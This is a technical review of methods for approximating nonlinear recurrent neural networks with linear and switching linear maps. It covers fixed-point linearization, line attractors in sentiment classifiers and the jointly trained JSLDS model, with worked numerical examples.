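# Switching and Piecewise-Linear Approximations of Nonlinear Recurrent Networks

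## Why a nonlinear recurrence resists being split into paths

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its *state*, from each step to the next. The state is the network's only record of earlier items. Recurrent networks dominated the modelling of text and other sequences until about 2018, when the transformer, which handles all positions of a sequence at once, replaced them (Gonzalez, 2026, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*). Neuroscientists use recurrent networks to model recordings of brain activity. These networks have also begun to return to language modelling. In *ParaRNN* (2025), classical recurrent networks performed competitively with modern architectures once a parallel training method had removed their speed disadvantage.

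Understanding a recurrent network involves working out how much each earlier input contributed to its present output. If the update from one state to the next is linear, these contributions can be calculated exactly, because the output is a sum with one term for each input. Most classical recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function at every step, and then in general no such sum exists. Researchers have therefore replaced the nonlinear update with linear maps. How much these maps can explain depends on which properties of a linear network are lost when the update is nonlinear.

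### The update, its derivatives and its fixed points

Write h_t for the state after step t and x_t for the input at step t. The network computes

h_t = F(h_(t-1), x_t)

with the same function F at every step. The past enters only through h_(t-1), so an input from a hundred steps ago can affect the output only by way of the whole chain of states in between.

The simplest useful F is an *affine map*, which multiplies the state by a matrix A, scaling and mixing its entries, and then adds a constant vector b. If b is zero, the map is linear. A typical nonlinear F does the same and then applies a curved function such as tanh to each entry of the result. Tanh barely changes small numbers, but it maps large positive numbers close to 1 and large negative ones close to −1.

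Close to any chosen state, a smooth F resembles an affine map. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, write the resemblance as

F(h, x) ≈ F(h*, x*) + J_rec (h − h*) + J_inp (x − x*).

Here h* is the *expansion point*, the state around which one linearizes, and x* is a reference input. The (i, j) entry of the *recurrent Jacobian* J_rec is the rate at which entry i of the new state changes with entry j of the old state. The *input Jacobian* J_inp gives the corresponding rates for the inputs. The right-hand side is affine in h and x. The approximation error grows with the distance from the expansion point and with how sharply F bends there.

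Some expansion points are better than others. A *fixed point* is a state that the update leaves unchanged for a given input, so that F(h*, x*) = h*, and a *slow point* is one that it changes only slightly. At an ordinary state, the approximation includes a constant drift, which is how far the state moves when it starts at the expansion point. At a fixed point the drift is zero, so the approximation is purely linear for small displacements. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, extended the idea to slow points, where the drift is too small to matter on the time scale at which the network operates. They consider a linearization usable when the linear term outweighs both the drift and the second-order term, the first correction for curvature.

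### Unrolling an affine recurrence

Suppose that every step is exactly affine, h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + c_t, where the vector c_t brings in the input. Substituting each step into the next gives, after three steps,

h_3 = c_3 + A_3 c_2 + A_3 A_2 c_1 + A_3 A_2 A_1 h_0.

The term that enters at time s is multiplied by every later transition matrix, and the final state is the sum of these products plus a similar term for the initial state.

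In a one-unit network with h_t = 0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t, each step halves the state and adds the input. If the state starts at zero and the input is 0.5 for three steps, the states are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The last state is the sum of 0.125 from the first input, which has been halved twice, 0.25 from the second and 0.5 from the third. Setting the first input to zero lowers the last state by exactly 0.125, whatever the other two inputs are. Each input's term in the sum equals the effect of removing that input, which is why one can read the sum as an explanation.

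Applying the affine map (A_1, b_1) and then (A_2, b_2) gives another affine map, with matrix A_2 A_1 and vector b_2 + A_2 b_1, so even a thousand steps reduce to one matrix and one vector. Gonzalez points out that general nonlinear functions have no comparably compact form when composed. For example, tanh(tanh(h + x_1) + x_2) does not reduce to a single tanh of a weighted sum, and each further step adds another nested tanh.

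In a network with many units, each term splits again into a sum over chains of units. In a chain from A_3 A_2 c_1, the input enters unit k, passes to unit j at the next step, and reaches unit i at the step after that. With 100 units, 10,000 such chains lead from the first input to any one entry of h_3. Each chain is a path through time that contributes a definite number to that entry.

### Paths in transformer circuits

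Researchers have developed the method of explaining a network by its paths most fully for transformers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied small transformers made only of attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. A linear readout of that total gives the logits, the scores for each possible next token. The model can be written as a product of layers, where each layer is the sum of a term that passes the stream on unchanged and one term per head. Expanding the product gives a sum in which every term is an end-to-end path. A one-layer model has one direct path from the input token to the logits and one path through each head; a second layer adds paths that go through two heads in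 turn.

A *path attribution* is the number that such an expansion assigns to one path as its contribution to the output.

The expansion is linear in the tokens only if the attention patterns are frozen, because how strongly a head attends to each position is itself a nonlinear function of the tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice, recording the attention patterns on the first run and reusing them on the second. The logits on the second run are then a linear function of the tokens. They used this method in an ablation experiment on a two-layer model. They reran the model with saved head outputs in place of fresh ones, which deleted every path longer than a chosen number of heads, and recorded the loss each time. Paths through two heads had a small marginal effect. The experiment does test a group of paths, but only with the attention patterns frozen, so it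 excludes any effect a token has by changing where the heads attend.

Full transformers also contain MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters and apply a curved function, the GeLU, to each unit. The expansion can pass through a frozen attention layer but not through a GeLU. A recurrent network with a tanh in its update has the same problem at every time step. The difficulty therefore begins with decomposing the network, the first step of reverse engineering in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025), which comes before describing the parts and validating the descriptions.

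### What the nonlinearity breaks

One unit is enough to show the trouble. Let

h_t = tanh(h_(t-1) + x_t), with h_0 = 0,

and feed in 0.5 three times. The first state is tanh(0.5) = 0.462, the second tanh(0.962) = 0.745 and the third tanh(1.245) = 0.847. If the same input kept arriving, the state would settle at 0.881, the fixed point for an input of 0.5. With a single unit the recurrent Jacobian is a single number, the local slope of tanh, which equals 1 − h_t². The table gives these slopes, and also what happens to the last state when one input at a time is set to zero and the network runs again.

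| Step | Input | State | Local slope | Last state without this input | Fall in last state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.786 | 0.745 | 0.102 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.445 | 0.731 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.847 | 0.283 | 0.632 | 0.215 |

Before rounding, the three falls sum to 0.432, about half of the 0.847 they would have to add up to. In the halving network, the corresponding falls summed exactly to the last state.

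The shortfall comes from saturation. With all three inputs present, the state sits high on the tanh curve, where the slope is shallow and extra input adds little. Without the first input, the other two act on a steeper part of the curve and make up for most of the loss. The slope at the last step is 0.283 in the original run and 0.445 without the first input. Removing one input therefore changes the multipliers that apply to the others, whereas in an affine recurrence the multiplier that carries old information forward does not depend on that information.

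So the first input has no single effect on the last state, because its effect depends on which other inputs are present. On its own, it raises the state from zero to 0.407. It adds 0.269 when only the third input is also present, 0.200 when only the second is, and 0.102 when both are. The largest effect is about four times the smallest.

Switching the inputs on one at a time, and crediting each with the rise it causes, gives contributions that sum to 0.847, but the contributions depend on the order. In chronological order, the first, second and third inputs get 0.407, 0.225 and 0.215. In reverse order, they get 0.102, 0.283 and 0.462. Both sets have the same sum, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) makes a related point about a method that Murdoch and Szlam published at about the same time. That method splits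 the output of an LSTM (a widely used gated recurrent network) into a telescoping sum, which is exact but not unique. The fact that contributions sum to the output is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Another exact scheme lists the effect each input has alone, then lists the corrections for inputs acting together. The individual effects are 0.407, 0.432 and 0.462, which add up to 1.301. Corrections for the three pairs of inputs total −0.493, and a correction for all three together adds 0.039, which brings the sum back to 0.847. This list is unique if "absent" means an input of zero. But most of its terms belong to pairs or larger groups of inputs, so they cannot be assigned to the path from any single input. The list also grows exponentially, since T inputs need 2^T − 1 terms, which is seven for three inputs and 1,023 for ten.

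### Recurrences whose transition depends only on the input

The update can vary a good deal and still be split into a sum over paths, provided that the transition matrix does not depend on the state. Foerster and colleagues built such a network. Each character of a text selects its own matrix and constant vector, and the network applies that affine map to the state, with no tanh in the recurrence. Their main model had 216 units and 27 matrices, one for each letter and one for the space.

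Removing the nonlinearity hurt performance little on the main task, predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. With about 1.28 million parameters, the network had a loss of 1.58 bits per character, compared with 1.58 to 1.59 for four standard recurrent networks of the same size. It did worse than they did at small sizes, and on a larger benchmark its loss was 1.36 bits, compared with 1.1 for an LSTM of similar size. The switching was essential, however, since a purely linear network with one matrix for all characters had a loss of 3.1 bits on the Wikipedia text.

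In return, every prediction splits exactly into contributions from earlier characters. After "annual reve", for example, the word could continue as "revenue" or "reverse". The letters "reve" alone favour "reverse", but adding the summed contribution of "annual" changes the prediction to "revenue".

Even here, the exact sum correctly divides up the run that took place but does not, by itself, predict a run with a different input. Each character's term includes the matrices of all later characters, so changing a character also changes the terms of earlier ones. If the halving network is modified to halve its state only when the input is 0.5 and keep the state whole when the input is zero, three inputs of 0.5 still give a final state of 0.875, and the second input's term is still 0.25. But setting the second input to zero lowers the final state by only 0.125, because the first input's contribution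 is halved one time fewer. The same limitation applies to transformers when their attention patterns are frozen.

Linear recurrent networks are now common. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines them as networks whose transition matrix depends only on the current input. Its examples, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, have both been trained at large scale. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) reports that removing the nonlinearity from the recurrence improved test accuracy on most tasks of a long-sequence benchmark. Its design keeps nonlinear blocks between the recurrent layers, so the sum over paths through time is exact within a layer, but a path from one layer to the next still passes through a nonlinear block.

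Designing the nonlinearity out of a recurrent network may limit what it can compute. Merrill and colleagues prove that nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that linear ones cannot, assuming that certain complexity classes differ, as theorists generally expect. In their experiments, only the nonlinear networks did well on the task of deciding whether two points of a graph are connected. For some computations, then, the transition needs to depend on the state, and an account that replaces this dependence with fixed matrices will omit a necessary part of the computation.

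Three families of methods nevertheless replace a state-dependent update with affine maps, each for a different purpose. The first is used to explain a trained network. Sussillo and Barak linearize the network around its fixed and slow points, and Smith and colleagues train a switching linear system alongside it. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used such a linearization to separate the effect of each word in a review from the effects of the others. The second family is used to model a system from measurements. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, reconstruct a dynamical system from time series with a network that is exactly affine inside each of a small number of regions.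 *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* applies the same architecture to study what nonlinearity does in sequence tasks. The third family is used for speed. Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, introduced DEER, an algorithm that repeatedly linearizes the whole trajectory until it reaches the states that step-by-step evaluation would have produced. They report training more than ten times faster than with the sequential method.

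## Linearizing a trained network around its fixed points

Fixed-point analysis leaves the trained network as it is. Sussillo and Barak search for its fixed and slow points and use the linearizations there to work out how the network performs its task. This approach has convincingly explained networks that keep a running total, including several trained on real text. It is much worse at reproducing what the same networks compute over many steps.

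### Finding the points

Running a network on a constant input until it stops moving finds only *stable* fixed points, or attractors, towards which all nearby states move. A *saddle* attracts states from some directions and repels them along others, so a trajectory approaches it and then leaves. To find saddles as well, Sussillo and Barak turned the search into a minimization. Their networks run in continuous time; for a network that moves in steps, the quantity to minimize is

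q(h) = ½ |F(h, x*) − h|²,

half the squared distance between a state and its update. It is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow point. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on typical inputs and record the states it visits.
2. Choose an input x* to hold fixed. Starting from hundreds or thousands of the recorded states, adjust each one to make q as small as possible.
3. Keep the end points whose q falls below a chosen tolerance, and discard duplicates.
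4. Compute the recurrent and input Jacobians at each remaining point.
5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of each recurrent Jacobian, and compare them with the directions of the inputs and the readout.

The search needs many starts because q has many local minima, and starting from states the network has visited keeps the search in the region where the network operates. Some minima are not fixed points. If a small parameter change makes two fixed points merge and vanish, q keeps a minimum where they used to be, which Sussillo and Barak call a ghost, and trajectories still slow down there.

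They applied the method to a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by brief input pulses. From 600 starting states they found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. To check that the network flips a bit by passing near a saddle, they gradually raised the size of one input pulse from 0 to 1. The trajectories passed closer to the saddle as the pulse grew, then crossed to the attractor with that bit flipped.

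### Reading eigenvalues and eigenvectors

Let d_t be the displacement h_t − h* from a fixed point. Near that point,

d_t ≈ J_rec d_(t-1) + J_inp (x_t − x*).

A right eigenvector of J_rec is a pattern of displacement that J_rec rescales without changing its direction, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. The pattern fades if the magnitude of λ is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and persists if λ is close to 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues produces a rotation, which appears as an oscillation. A fading pattern shrinks to about 37% of its size over one time constant, which is 1/|ln|λ|| steps. The time constant is 1.4 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999.

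The left eigenvectors determine how much of each pattern an input sets off, which cannot be predicted only from which units the input excites. For example, a two-unit network whose recurrent Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.5) has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. The right eigenvector for eigenvalue 1 is (1, 0), so the lasting pattern involves only the first unit. The matching left eigenvector is (1, 2), so an initial displacement (a, b) leaves a lasting trace of a + 2b in that unit. A push of 1 to the second unit alone gives (0, 1), then (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.25), and approaches (2, 0), so the network stores the input in the first unit. A displacement of (2, −1) initially moves the first unit strongly but fades away, because its lasting trace is 2 + 2(−1) = 0.

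Eigenvalues can also be used to make numerical predictions. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, selected by a constant input. For each input they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions, and the frequency implied by its complex eigenvalues closely matched the target. This worked even though the trajectories ran far from the fixed points. To find out why, they compared terms of the expansion and found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the second-order term on every trajectory.

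### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees

The Hartman–Grobman theorem gives the method its theoretical support. It applies to *hyperbolic* fixed points, which for a network that updates in discrete steps are those where no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. In Smith and colleagues' summary, the nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization near such a point. More exactly, if the update is smooth and locally invertible, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns the trajectories of one into those of the other. A saddle of the linear map is therefore a saddle of the network, with the same number of unstable directions. The theorem does not specify the size of the neighbourhood or bound the numerical error inside it, and it assumes a constant input.

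Memory makes this guarantee harder to rely on, because a network can hold a value for a long time only if some eigenvalue is close to 1. For example, the one-unit network h_t = tanh(h_(t-1) + x_t) with zero input has a fixed point at 0, where the slope is exactly 1. The linearization therefore predicts that a state of 0.5 will stay at 0.5 forever, but the state actually falls to 0.305 after ten steps and 0.119 after a hundred. Raising the weight on h_(t-1) from 1 to just 1.01 makes the fixed point at 0 unstable and creates two stable ones near ±0.17.

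With a factor of 0.999 instead, the point is barely hyperbolic, so the theorem applies. But the linear map shrinks the state by 0.1% per step, which outweighs the effect of the curvature only for states smaller than about 0.055. A stored value of 0.5 is far outside that range. Smith and colleagues note that non-hyperbolic points have not seemed to cause major problems in practice. Still, the justification for linearizing a memory network has to come mostly from tests of that network.

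### A line of fixed points in sentiment classifiers

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the method on networks that process a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. They trained a vanilla network and three architectures that use gates to control what stays in the state: the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate network. The datasets were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On Yelp the LSTM reached 95.05% accuracy, compared with 93.37% for a bag-of-words model, which adds up a weight for each word regardless of order.

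For each architecture, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve roughly parallel to the readout weights. Such a curve is a *line attractor* if states off the curve move towards it and states on it stay where they are. A small displacement along the curve leads to another approximate fixed point, so it barely grows or shrinks, and the eigenvalue in that direction is close to 1. Positive words move the state one way along the curve, negative words move it the other way, and neutral words hardly move it, so the state's position serves as a running score.

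The linearization gives a formula for each word's contribution. If the network starts at a fixed point and k steps separate a word x from the end of the review, the word's effect on the final state is

(J_rec)^k J_inp x = Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x),

where r_a and ℓ_a are the right and left eigenvectors for eigenvalue λ_a. The number in brackets is the amount of pattern a that the word sets off, λ_a^k is the fraction that survives, and r_a is the direction in which it is stored. The formula is a path decomposition of the kind an affine recurrence allows, with one term for each word and no interactions.

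In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest pattern had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while an average review had about 175 words. Most other patterns faded too fast to matter. For the slowest pattern, λ is nearly 1, so a word has almost the same effect wherever it appears. At every fixed point, ℓ_1 · J_inp x was large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and close to zero for neutral words. The direction r_1 ran along the line of fixed points, so positive and negative words move the state in opposite directions along it, and the LSTM comes close to counting them.

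*The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh et al., 2020) extended the analysis to tasks with more classes. With N unordered classes, such as news topics, the slow points fill a region with N − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. There is one dimension fewer than there are classes because only the relative scores of the classes matter. For star ratings from one to five, the slow points lay near a plane because the classes have an order and evidence for neighbouring ratings overlaps. The number of dimensions depends on both the data and how strongly training penalizes large weights.

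### How "not" changes the words after it

A sum with one term per word cannot represent "not bad", because the term for "bad" is the same whether or not "not" comes before it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, showed that the best network uses word combinations like this. When they shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews, the accuracy of a GRU fell by about 4%, to near the level of a bag-of-words model.

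They first found the mechanism in a toy language in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the values of the next four. Ordinary sentiment words moved the state along the line attractor, but these two *modifiers* pushed it off the line. The input Jacobian was different there, so the same next word had a different effect. The state then returned to the line, after one step for "extremely" and after four for "not". To describe this, they linearized only in the input, around the state h_mod that follows the modifier, which makes the next word's effect approximately J_inp(h_mod) x. In the toy network, effects calculated this way averaged about 92% of the true ones.

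In the GRU trained on Yelp they looked for modifiers by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian. The search picked out "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious words such as "zero" and "poisoning". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in where the modifiers pushed the state. Displacements in these directions decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. The change in the input Jacobian also had a simple form:

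J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ_p [m_p · (h_mod − h*)] A_p.

Each m_p is a direction off the line, and each A_p is a fixed matrix. One such term captured 83% of the variation, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%. When this matrix acts on the next word, the result includes a number determined by "not" multiplied by a vector determined by "bad". Like the pair corrections in the tanh network, this product depends on both words.

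Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also removed the part of the network's state in the modifier directions at every step. This lowered accuracy about as much as shuffling the words, whereas removing three random directions had a negligible effect. In a second check, they added fading modifier effects, and extra weight for the start and end of a review, to a bag-of-words model. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, which closed about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. The description therefore covers most of what the GRU gains from word order, but it required linearizing the network at states both on the line and off it.

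### Choices that shape the result

A network's fixed points depend on the input that the analyst holds constant. For the three-bit memory, Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero, because the pulses were brief and they wanted to know what happens between them. For the sine-wave network, they kept the constant input on, because the relevant fixed points did not exist without it. The sentiment studies used zero. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tried the average word vector and got the same results, but that vector was itself almost zero. The choice can matter a great deal. With zero input, the linearized one-unit tanh network looks like a perfect memory, but with the input held at 0.5, the slope at the fixed point is only 0.22, so most of a disturbance disappears in one step.

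The tolerance for q determines what counts as fixed. Aitken and colleagues call a point fixed if it barely moves over the length of a typical phrase, which ties the tolerance to the task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues required q below 10⁻⁸, with q defined as the squared movement averaged over units. A typical unit then moves by at most about 0.0001 per step, or 0.02 over an average Yelp review if it keeps moving in the same direction. The software package canns also uses 10⁻⁸ by default, but defines q as half the squared movement summed over all units. In a network of 100 units, this lets a typical unit move only about a seventh as far per step, so thresholds from different studies are not directly comparable.

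A stricter tolerance gives better linear maps but fewer of them. Sussillo and Barak faced this trade-off in a network that had to output the average of the last two input pulses. The network stored the two values on a plane of slow points. They chose a tolerance of about 10⁻¹⁰ to balance accurate maps against full coverage of the plane.

Choosing which point to expand around is harder, because the search returns a list of points without matching them to states. The usual rule is to take the point nearest the current state. This can go wrong, for example in a one-bit memory, h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1)), which has attractors at ±0.958, where the slope is 0.17, and a saddle at 0, where the slope is 2. The rule switches from the saddle to the upper attractor at a state of 0.479.

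| State | Nearest fixed point | Predicted next state | True next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0 | 0.940 | 0.735 |
| 0.49 | 0.958 | 0.880 | 0.753 |

Both predictions are too high, and the predicted next state falls as the current state rises. Each map is accurate near its own fixed point, but the state has to cross the region between the two points when the stored value changes. Instead of using the rule, Smith and colleagues train a second network to supply the expansion point.

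### One-step accuracy and free-running error

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested their linearization one step at a time. At each word, they linearized around the fixed point nearest the LSTM's true state and compared the predicted next state with the true one. The error was about 10% of the state's size. When they ran the linear model freely, feeding its own output back in, small errors accumulated and its trajectory diverged from the LSTM's. The linearized LSTM also classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the poor performance came from approximation error rather than a lack of expressive power.

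Low one-step error is easy to achieve when the state changes slowly. Suppose a network keeps 99% of a stored value at each step, and a model of it predicts that the value never changes. The model's one-step error is about 1%, but after 175 steps the network has kept only 17% of the value, while the model still predicts the full value. The sentiment networks also change slowly when they have no input. Their states almost stopped moving within a few steps, and many moved little from the start. It is therefore useful to compare the 10% error with the error from predicting no change.

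The one-step test also replaces the model's state with the true one after every word, which erases past errors and helps to select the right fixed point. The formula for a word's effect applies the same Jacobian k times in a row without this correction. If the relevant eigenvalue is close to 1, an error made at one step persists to the end, and errors in the same direction add up. A linearization can therefore pass the one-step test and still give wrong contributions for words early in a review. The finding that positive and negative words push in opposite directions is more reliable, because it held at every fixed point and does not depend on repeated multiplication by the Jacobian.

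Free-running simulation can work in simpler cases. For the two-pulse averaging network, Sussillo and Barak switched among linear maps at 2,000 slow points, always using the map for the point nearest the simulated state. They ran the full network while a pulse arrived, then ran only the linear maps for 20 seconds. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for the newest value and 0.074 for the one before it. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, for pulses that ranged from −1 to 1. The second error is large, given that the full network's mean squared error was about 10⁻⁷.

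### A network that works away from its fixed point

All these analyses assume that the fixed points organize what the network does on its normal input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) describes networks for which this assumption fails. They are vanilla networks driven by random noise and trained to reproduce the statistics of symbols emitted by a hidden Markov model. Such a model jumps at random between a few discrete states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. Without noise, the trained network's activity always settled at a single fixed point, although one might expect an attractor for each hidden state.

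With noise, the state instead travelled around closed orbits, moving slowly through regions that corresponded to different outputs and quickly between them. The orbits grew with the variance of the noise. A linear model around the fixed point cannot produce this, because zero-mean noise leaves the average state of a linear system at the fixed point. Torre and colleagues found that the second-order effects of the noise mattered, and concluded that standard linearization around fixed points offered "limited insight".

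They therefore examined the network along the trajectories it actually followed, computing Jacobians there and starting many short runs from each location. In the slow regions, the most likely output stayed the same for more than eight steps on average. In neighboring "kick-zones", it changed after two to eight steps. Fast transitions followed, in which the noise made little difference. They traced these transitions to two groups of three units that switch on as a transition begins. Silencing these units trapped the state in its current slow region.

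## Training a switching linear system alongside the network

Fixed-point analysis begins after training ends, so training does not optimize the accuracy of its linear maps. Smith and colleagues instead train the network and a switching linear model of it together, with a penalty for any difference between the two. The resulting model can run through a whole trial without correction and stay within a few percent of the network. But the penalty also affects the network, so the model may describe a different network from the one ordinary training would have produced.

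### Switching between linear regimes

A *switching linear dynamical system* (SLDS) has several sets of linear dynamics and applies one of them at each step. In the classical form, a discrete switch z_t takes one of K values, and the state follows

h_t = A^(z_t) h_(t-1) + V^(z_t) x_t + b^(z_t) + noise.

Each value of the switch has its own transition matrix A, input matrix V and constant vector b. The switch usually follows a Markov chain, so the probability of its next value depends only on its current one. Because the state doesn't affect which dynamics come next, this is a poor match for a network whose update depends on where its state is. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) lets the switch probabilities depend on the state as well. The model in effect divides the state space into regions, each with its own linear dynamics.

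Neuroscientists fit both kinds of model to recordings, and they have to choose K themselves. More regimes describe curved dynamics better, but each adds a full set of matrices, and for a state with 100 entries, A alone has 10,000 numbers. The regimes also share no parameters, so data from one region do not help estimate the dynamics of a neighboring region.

### How the JSLDS works

The *Jacobian switching linear dynamical system* (JSLDS) of Smith and colleagues takes all its matrices from a nonlinear network F. It has its own state a_t, of the same size as the network's state h_t, and updates it by

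e_t = E(a_(t-1)),

a_t = e_t + J_rec(e_t) (a_(t-1) − e_t) + J_inp(e_t) (x_t − x*).

The *expansion network* E is a small two-layer feedforward network that takes the previous state and returns an expansion point e_t. The model then computes the Jacobians of F at that point and applies the resulting affine map. E therefore replaces both the numerical search for fixed points and the rule for choosing among them. The reference input x* is zero or, in a task with a constant context signal, the value of that signal.

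Because every matrix comes from the same F, an extra expansion point adds no parameters. E can return a handful of points or a continuous curve of them, and training determines the number of regimes. However, the model has no noise term, so it gives no probabilities. Its expansion point depends only on the previous state, so each new input acts linearly at the step when it arrives.

A full first-order expansion would include the drift F(e_t, x*) − e_t. The JSLDS leaves it out, which is correct only if e_t is a fixed point. For example, the one-bit memory h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1)) moves a state of 0.47 to 0.735. Expanding around any of its fixed points without the drift term doesn't give this value, but expanding around 0.15 nearly does. The slope there is 1.83, so the formula gives 0.15 + 1.83 × 0.32 = 0.736. Yet 0.15 is far from fixed, since the network moves it to 0.291 in one step. With the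 expansion point held in place, the formula also multiplies small changes in the state by 1.83, while the network multiplies them by 0.92. A switching model can therefore follow a trajectory closely even when its expansion points have no special role in the network's dynamics.

### The four terms of the loss

Smith and colleagues prevent this by training F and E on a weighted sum of four terms,

L = λ_RNN L_RNN + λ_JSLDS L_JSLDS + λ_e R_e + λ_a R_a.

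L_RNN and L_JSLDS are the task losses of the network and the linear model, which share one readout. The other two are regularizers:

R_e = Σ_t |e_t − F(e_t, x*)|² and R_a = Σ_t |a_t − h_t|².

| Term | Weight used | What it penalizes | Risk if it is missing or too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_RNN | 3 for memory, 1 otherwise | The network's errors on the task | Only its resemblance to the linear model ties the network to the task |
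| L_JSLDS | 1 | The linear model's errors on the task | The linear model learns the task only by copying states, and small state errors may spoil its output |
| R_e | 100 | Expansion points that F moves | The model switches around arbitrary points, such as 0.15 in the one-bit memory |
| R_a | 10 or 20 | Differences between the two states | Both systems solve the task but follow different trajectories, so one does not explain the other |

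Smith and colleagues advise giving R_e the highest priority, because the method is pointless unless the expansion points are close to fixed or slow points. R_a should be large enough to keep the two states together, though on some tasks it competes with the task losses. They suggest setting λ_JSLDS to zero if the aim is mainly a more interpretable nonlinear network, and λ_RNN to zero if the aim is only a switching linear model with shared parameters. They give no results for these settings.

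The parameters of F appear in all four terms, and training adjusts them at the same time as those of E. Training can therefore reduce the regularizers by improving the expansion points that E produces or by making F easier to linearize.

In the one-bit memory, training E alone cannot reduce the loss enough. With weights of 100 and 10, an expansion point of 0.15 adds 2.0 to the loss at the step from 0.47 because it is not a fixed point. The upper attractor, at 0.958, adds 0.20 because its map's prediction of the next state is off by 0.14. Changing the network helps much more. Lowering the recurrent weight from 2 to 1.01 moves the two attractors to about ±0.17, and the network can still store a bit. The slope at the attractors rises from 0.17 to 0.98, and the slope at the saddle falls from 2 to 1.01. The maps at the saddle and the upper attractor then nearly agree, and halfway between these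 points both predict the next state to within about 1%. In the original network, the corresponding errors were 29% for the saddle's map and 18% for the attractor's.

### Memory, integration and reaching

Smith and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic tasks and one set of neural recordings. For the synthetic tasks, they measured the distance between the network's state and its linear approximation, divided by the size of the network's state and averaged over held-out trials. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten random initializations.

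| Task | Standard linearization, one step ahead | JSLDS, running freely |
|---|---|---|
| 3-bit memory | 0.290 ± 0.021 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.385 ± 0.038 | 0.0091 ± 0.0004 |

The baseline was a separate network trained in the ordinary way and scored with the same one-step test as the sentiment LSTM. The JSLDS never received the true state as a correction, so the table understates its advantage in simulation. But the JSLDS was compared with a network trained to resemble it, so the figures do not separate the benefit of better expansion points from that of a network that is easier to linearize. Applying the nearest-point rule to the co-trained network would help separate them. The trials were 25 steps long, much shorter than a typical review in the sentiment studies.

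In the memory task, each of three channels received −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability at every step, and a GRU with 100 units had to output the last nonzero value on each channel. Smith and colleagues coded −1 as (1, 0) and +1 as (0, 1) so that the models did not need to act nonlinearly on the input. If a bit holds +1, another +1 should do nothing, but a −1 should flip it. A linear function of a single number cannot do this, because opposite inputs have opposite effects. With two numbers per channel, the input Jacobian can be zero for one number and large for the other.

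The expansion points formed eight clusters, one for each combination of bits, and the linearizations within a cluster were almost identical. The linearizations in all eight clusters were *marginally stable*, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, so displacements in those directions faded or grew only slowly. Different random initializations led to the same solution. A numerical search of the co-trained GRU also found its slowest points close to these eight clusters.

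Smith and colleagues used the left eigenvectors to explain how the network updates its memory. They multiplied the leading ones at each cluster by the effect of each of the six possible pulses. Essentially only the pulses that would flip a bit gave a nonzero result. With the bits at −1, +1 and −1, for example, the network responded to +1 on the first channel, −1 on the second and +1 on the third, but not to the opposite pulses.

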